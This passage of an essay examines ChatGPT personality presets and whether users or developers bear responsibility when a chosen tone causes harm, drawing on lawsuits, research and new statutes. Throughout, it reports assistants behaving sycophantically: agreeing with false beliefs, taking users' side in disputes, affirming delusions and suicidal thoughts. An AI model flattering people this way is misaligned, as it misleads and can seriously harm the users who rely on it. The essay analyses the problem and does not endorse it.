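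Users who want to change a model's behavior don't always succeed either. One survey participant noticed that recent models were "awfully sycophantic" and tried to stop it with instructions, but found the model "quite resistant".

According to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, users can choose whichever style feels "most useful or enjoyable". When people ask for advice about a quarrel, the more enjoyable answer may be less useful, and the ratings in these experiments suggest that people can't easily tell the difference.

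One advantage of presets is that people can choose them in advance. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings just after an AI had taken a side in a dispute, when approval was most welcome. Someone who selects Candid while calm might be glad of it during an argument a month later, even if they would not have chosen it then. The choice isn't binding, since they can switch back at any time. An experiment could ask people to pick a tone before and after describing a conflict, and count how many change their minds.

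Cheng and colleagues don't expect users' preferences or market forces to solve the problem of sycophancy. They suggest that regulators could require developers to test models for it before release. If an assistant offers a menu of presets, such a test would have to cover each one.

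## Who is responsible for a tone the user selected

A company whose assistant flattered someone into a bad decision could reply that the person had selected the warmest tone on the menu. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft seems to have defended itself this way, but the reasoning is simple and many people will find it appealing:

1. The user chose the tone.
2. Whoever chooses a setting accepts its foreseeable results.
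3. So the user must answer for what the tone led to.

With many products, users are responsible for the results of the settings they choose. Someone who sets an alarm for five in the morning can't complain to the manufacturer when it rings at five. Whether the same is true of presets depends on what users know about the tone, how much of it they control and what else they could have chosen.

### What the user could foresee

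The developer can foresee more of a preset's effects than the user can. A ChatGPT user sees a label and perhaps a short description, which are enough to predict that Cynical will tease and Quirky will joke. They don't indicate that a warm assistant might accept a false belief more readily, and OpenAI tells users that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". OpenAI can test every preset, read the research on warm models and draw on its own experience of April 2025.

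A user who gets a false answer under the Friendly preset hasn't accepted the risk of one. If the preset didn't make the error more likely, the user's choice didn't cause it. If the preset did make it more likely, the choice mattered, but the user made it after reading that the preset would affect only style.

This reasoning doesn't cover harm from the tone itself. A person who picks Cynical and then dislikes the sarcasm has received the tone described. Similarly, someone who orders the hottest curry on a menu accepts that it will burn, but doesn't accept the risk of food poisoning.

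A developer could display a warning, such as "Friendly may agree with you more often than it should". Anyone who read this and still chose Friendly would have accepted more of the risk. But the warning would also prove that the developer knew about the fault, and it would do little for someone too distressed to consider it when selecting the preset.

### Control and alternatives

The user chooses a preset, but the developer determines how it behaves. When the developer rewrote Listener as Friendly, for example, people who had picked Listener had not obviously agreed to Friendly. The developer can also withdraw a harmful preset for everyone, while a user who notices the harm can only stop using it. Being able to prevent harm easily is a common reason for having a duty to prevent it.

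Users can choose another preset, write their own instructions, or switch to another assistant. But the same developer writes all the presets, which differ in manner, and doesn't publish how often each one makes errors or flatters the user. A user who wants warmth without extra agreement therefore can't tell which preset offers it.

Some users become responsible over time. If a man's friends tell him that his assistant agrees with everything he says, and he keeps following its advice about his marriage, he bears some responsibility for ignoring them. But he would bear the same responsibility if he had kept the default, so it doesn't come from selecting a tone.

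The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that any responsibility the user takes on reduces the developer's. Courts divide compensation into shares that add up to 100 per cent, but moral responsibility doesn't have to work that way. If a driver speeds across a badly built bridge and it collapses, the driver's fault doesn't reduce the engineers' fault for building it badly.

### Why adults should have the choice

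Adults want different things from an assistant, and a single persona still imposes somebody's taste on them. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid raters shape a model that everyone uses. They cite one data set in which five contractors supplied half of the feedback and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent. Those figures come from early research models, and companies now collect feedback from far more people, but someone still decides how the default should sound.

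Simo made the same point for OpenAI when she wrote that millions of versions of ChatGPT would be "far better than us deciding" how one version should sound for everyone. A reader who replied to her essay said ChatGPT had helped them get over psychological abuse, partly because a digital friend could be there at three in the morning. The reader also complained that OpenAI's safety routing had too often got in the way. If OpenAI removed every warm option to protect other people, it would take something valuable from this reader, who hadn't asked for protection.

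Users can see an explicit setting and reverse it, and they also know what tone to expect. Someone who selected Cynical knows that a sarcastic reply isn't a sign of sudden hostility. When a model silently adapts to each user instead, the user hasn't agreed to the change and may not notice it.

Accepting some bad results is part of being free to choose a tone. If developers had to answer for every joke that annoyed someone, they would probably offer only the blandest tone, and people who enjoy other tones would lose them. I think the argument for holding users responsible mostly works for the manner of a reply. For example, a user who asked for brevity shouldn't blame the developer when replies leave out small talk.

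Kirk and colleagues also count autonomy among the benefits of personalisation, because control over a model's behaviour can give people a sense of ownership. But autonomy depends on people engaging without pressure, so they say the benefit arises only if there are enough protections on how companies collect personal data. A menu of tones requires very little data, so it is one of the less worrying forms of personalisation in this respect.

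### What a developer takes on with each option

A developer that offers a preset writes the character, gives it an attractive name and recommends it for particular purposes. OpenAI's help page lists Friendly as best for "decision support, personal reflection, and planning", and Candid for moments when the user feels stuck. Poor advice can do real damage in these situations. Even though the user selects the preset, the developer has to make sure that it is sound and that it is safe for the recommended uses.

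Kirk and colleagues note that many benefits of personalisation share a source with its risks. A more useful model may encourage over-reliance, and a more empathetic one may lead people to form unhealthy attachments or reveal sensitive information. Some of these risks, they write, arise because a system works "too well". A developer that takes credit for the comfort a warm preset gives can't easily treat the attachment as the user's own doing, since the same design produced both.

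"Personalisation within Bounds" (March 2023) proposes three levels of control over personalisation: fixed national or supranational restrictions, the provider's own restrictions and requirements, and the individual user's requests. The paper predates much personalisation in public assistants and is about models that learn from each user's feedback, but its levels also suit presets well. A law might forbid encouraging self-harm, a developer might require honesty under every preset, and the user would then choose how much the assistant jokes or uses emoji.

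It seems reasonable that whoever sets a limit should answer for it. Users can change a preset they find too chatty, but if a preset confirms a delusion, the developer is responsible, whatever tone the user prefers. Because the developer's restrictions are optional in this scheme, a developer could set very loose ones and then describe the results as the user's preference. The scheme therefore protects users only if the legal limits are adequate.

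### Blaming the person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and drained cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the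 plant's management had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

Elish argues that blaming the operators hid the people who had designed the control room, run the plant and neglected the industry's standards, though she doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. Someone using a preset is in a similar position in one respect, because they see a single answer and have no indicator showing whether Efficient would have contradicted them where Friendly agreed. A record of the setting, by contrast, is easy for the company to find afterwards and for the public to understand.

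Unlike plant operators, who are trained, paid and expected to intervene, ChatGPT's users have no such duties, so blaming them for a failure would be even less fair. However, a moral crumple zone exists only if people actually blame the user. Presets have made it possible to shift blame this way, but there is no good evidence yet that anyone has done so.

### Three users

A man might select Friendly, which OpenAI recommends for personal reflection, to think through a quarrel with his sister. If the assistant keeps taking his side over several evenings and he cuts off contact with her, he is responsible for that decision, because the assistant did not make it for him and he could have asked a friend. The developer is responsible for the quality of the advice. His choice of preset makes a difference only if Friendly takes his side more often than Default would, and he had no way to know that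 when he chose it. He would have much less reason to complain if the description had said "tends to take your side".

The next user, who has Friendly selected, has flu and writes that she thinks her leftover antibiotics will help. The assistant agrees, and she has an allergic reaction to the drug, which doesn't work against viruses. The developer's claim that the preset changes only style is part of the problem, because it gave her a reason not to worry about the setting. The autonomy defence doesn't help the developer, since she chose the preset based on a false description. Arguably she should have checked the advice, but that would have been equally true under Default. All this assumes that the preset made the error more likely. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT's Friendly preset does, and if it doesn't, OpenAI's description is accurate and the assistant just gave a wrong answer, as it could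 have under any preset.

The last user has never opened the settings. The developer rewarded flattery while training a preset, and the flattery spread to the default, as the goblin habit did. The assistant praises the user's hopeless business plan, and he invests his savings in it. The first premise of the argument is false for him, because he didn't choose the tone. The developer might answer that the user could have switched to a blunter preset, but he didn't know about the problem, and the flattery might have spread there too. It wouldn't make sense to blame the people who chose the flattering preset either, because they wanted a pleasant assistant and the developer decided how to train it.

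The same reasoning protects people who don't use the assistant. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion about a relative and the user attacks the relative, she can't have accepted the risks of a tone that someone else selected.

### Misuse as a defence in the ChatGPT suits

OpenAI has cited a user's conduct in its defense in court, though not a choice of tone. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, sued the company for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, the company's response that November listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's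 blame for teen's suicide*.

OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It claimed that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), didn't mention misuse. In it, the company said the original complaint had quoted selectively from his chats and that its response included "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances.

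The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming the teenager, Adam Raine, for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). That objection would be even stronger for a preset. Misuse means doing something the company didn't intend or allow, and a company can hardly say that about choosing an option it offered. It would have to argue that the user had knowingly accepted a risk or been careless. Raine's case can't settle this, since he died about four months before ChatGPT had presets.

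In February 2026 a California court combined 12 cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion to combine them, but warns that such a motion is partisan. Five of those eight involve deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. An argument about what adults may choose for themselves wouldn't apply to the 16- and 17-year-olds.

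Several of the claims concern sycophancy, the fault OpenAI admitted in April 2025. Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness, is suing over a product he calls "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) also alleges that OpenAI gave consumers no warning. If a court accepts that, it will be hard to argue that users like him knowingly accepted the risk.

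The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects them to join the coordinated cases. The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence since then. A lawyer quoted in *California Cases to Watch in 2026* said he was particularly interested in how courts and juries would divide fault between companies and users, because nobody had yet tested this.

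Two lawsuits show how a user's conduct could matter differently for different victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a judge refused to halt the federal suit, partly because he doubted that the state suit would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide who was at fault. If a company argued that a user had chosen his assistant's tone, it could make that argument only about the user's own death.

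Since *Daly v. General Motors* in 1978, California courts have been able to reduce compensation for a defective product in proportion to the injured person's own fault. If they applied this rule to presets, a user's choice of preset might reduce an award without eliminating it. The company would first have to show that the user chose carelessly, which would be difficult if its help page had recommended that preset for the user's purpose.

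### Is a tone a design or a form of speech?

A court has to decide whether an assistant is a product before it can divide the fault for a defect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies to language models, because courts have usually treated software as a service. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, partly on this ground, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

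The most relevant ruling so far is about Character.AI, an app that offers chatbots with many personalities. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after allegedly becoming obsessed with one of them, and his mother sued. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, including wrongful death and unfair trade practices, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that the judge treated the app as a product where the defect came from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

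The boy had allegedly created some of the chatbots he talked to, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. That is a much larger contribution than picking Friendly from a menu, yet the claim survived a motion to dismiss. The ruling's significance is limited, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much the boy's role in creating the characters mattered.

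Under the judge's distinction, a preset could count as either design or expression. A plaintiff would probably describe a reward for warmth, or a failure to test for sycophancy, as design, while the company would describe a warm reply as expression. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes a motion in which Character.AI had also argued that the suit would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. A user who has picked a tone looks more like a willing listener than one who was given the default, so I suspect a company might use the selection to support its free speech argument instead of blaming the user directly. No court seems to have considered this argument.

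### Statutes and regulators

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a company can argue that the user was at fault. The law might even make this defence more attractive, because the company needs another explanation for the harm.

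Senate Bill 243, which took effect in California on the same day, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users and must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also give break reminders to users they know are minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties fall on the operator, and the law as passed contains no exception for a persona the user selected. A warm preset combined with memory might make a general assistant more likely to count as a companion chatbot, so offering the preset could bring extra duties, though no court appears to have tested this inference.

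In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and a way to notify users who had received harmful answers. The letter isn't law, but the attorneys general warned that weak safeguards could break existing state laws. They treated sycophancy as a problem for companies to find and fix, not for users to avoid by changing their settings. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the Texas attorney general has since sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

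The European Union's new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, which is still an open question in the United States. Compensation can cover medically recognised damage to psychological health. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to exclude their liability to injured people, and they generally remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. However, the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product, so a company might still argue that a harmful reply was only information. Member states have to write the rules into national law, and their courts will have to decide when an assistant that changes every few weeks counts as a new product.

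None of these laws, rulings or demands appears to mention a personality selected by the user, but the directive's general rules suggest how a European court might handle one. Courts decide whether a product is defective by considering the safety people are entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presented it and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A promise that presets change only style would raise that expectation and help the woman who took the antibiotics. The company could still argue that she should have checked with a doctor, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. It could not argue that the man who never opened the settings chose the tone, but he might recover nothing under the directive, because it covers injury, property damage and data loss, not money lost on a bad investment.
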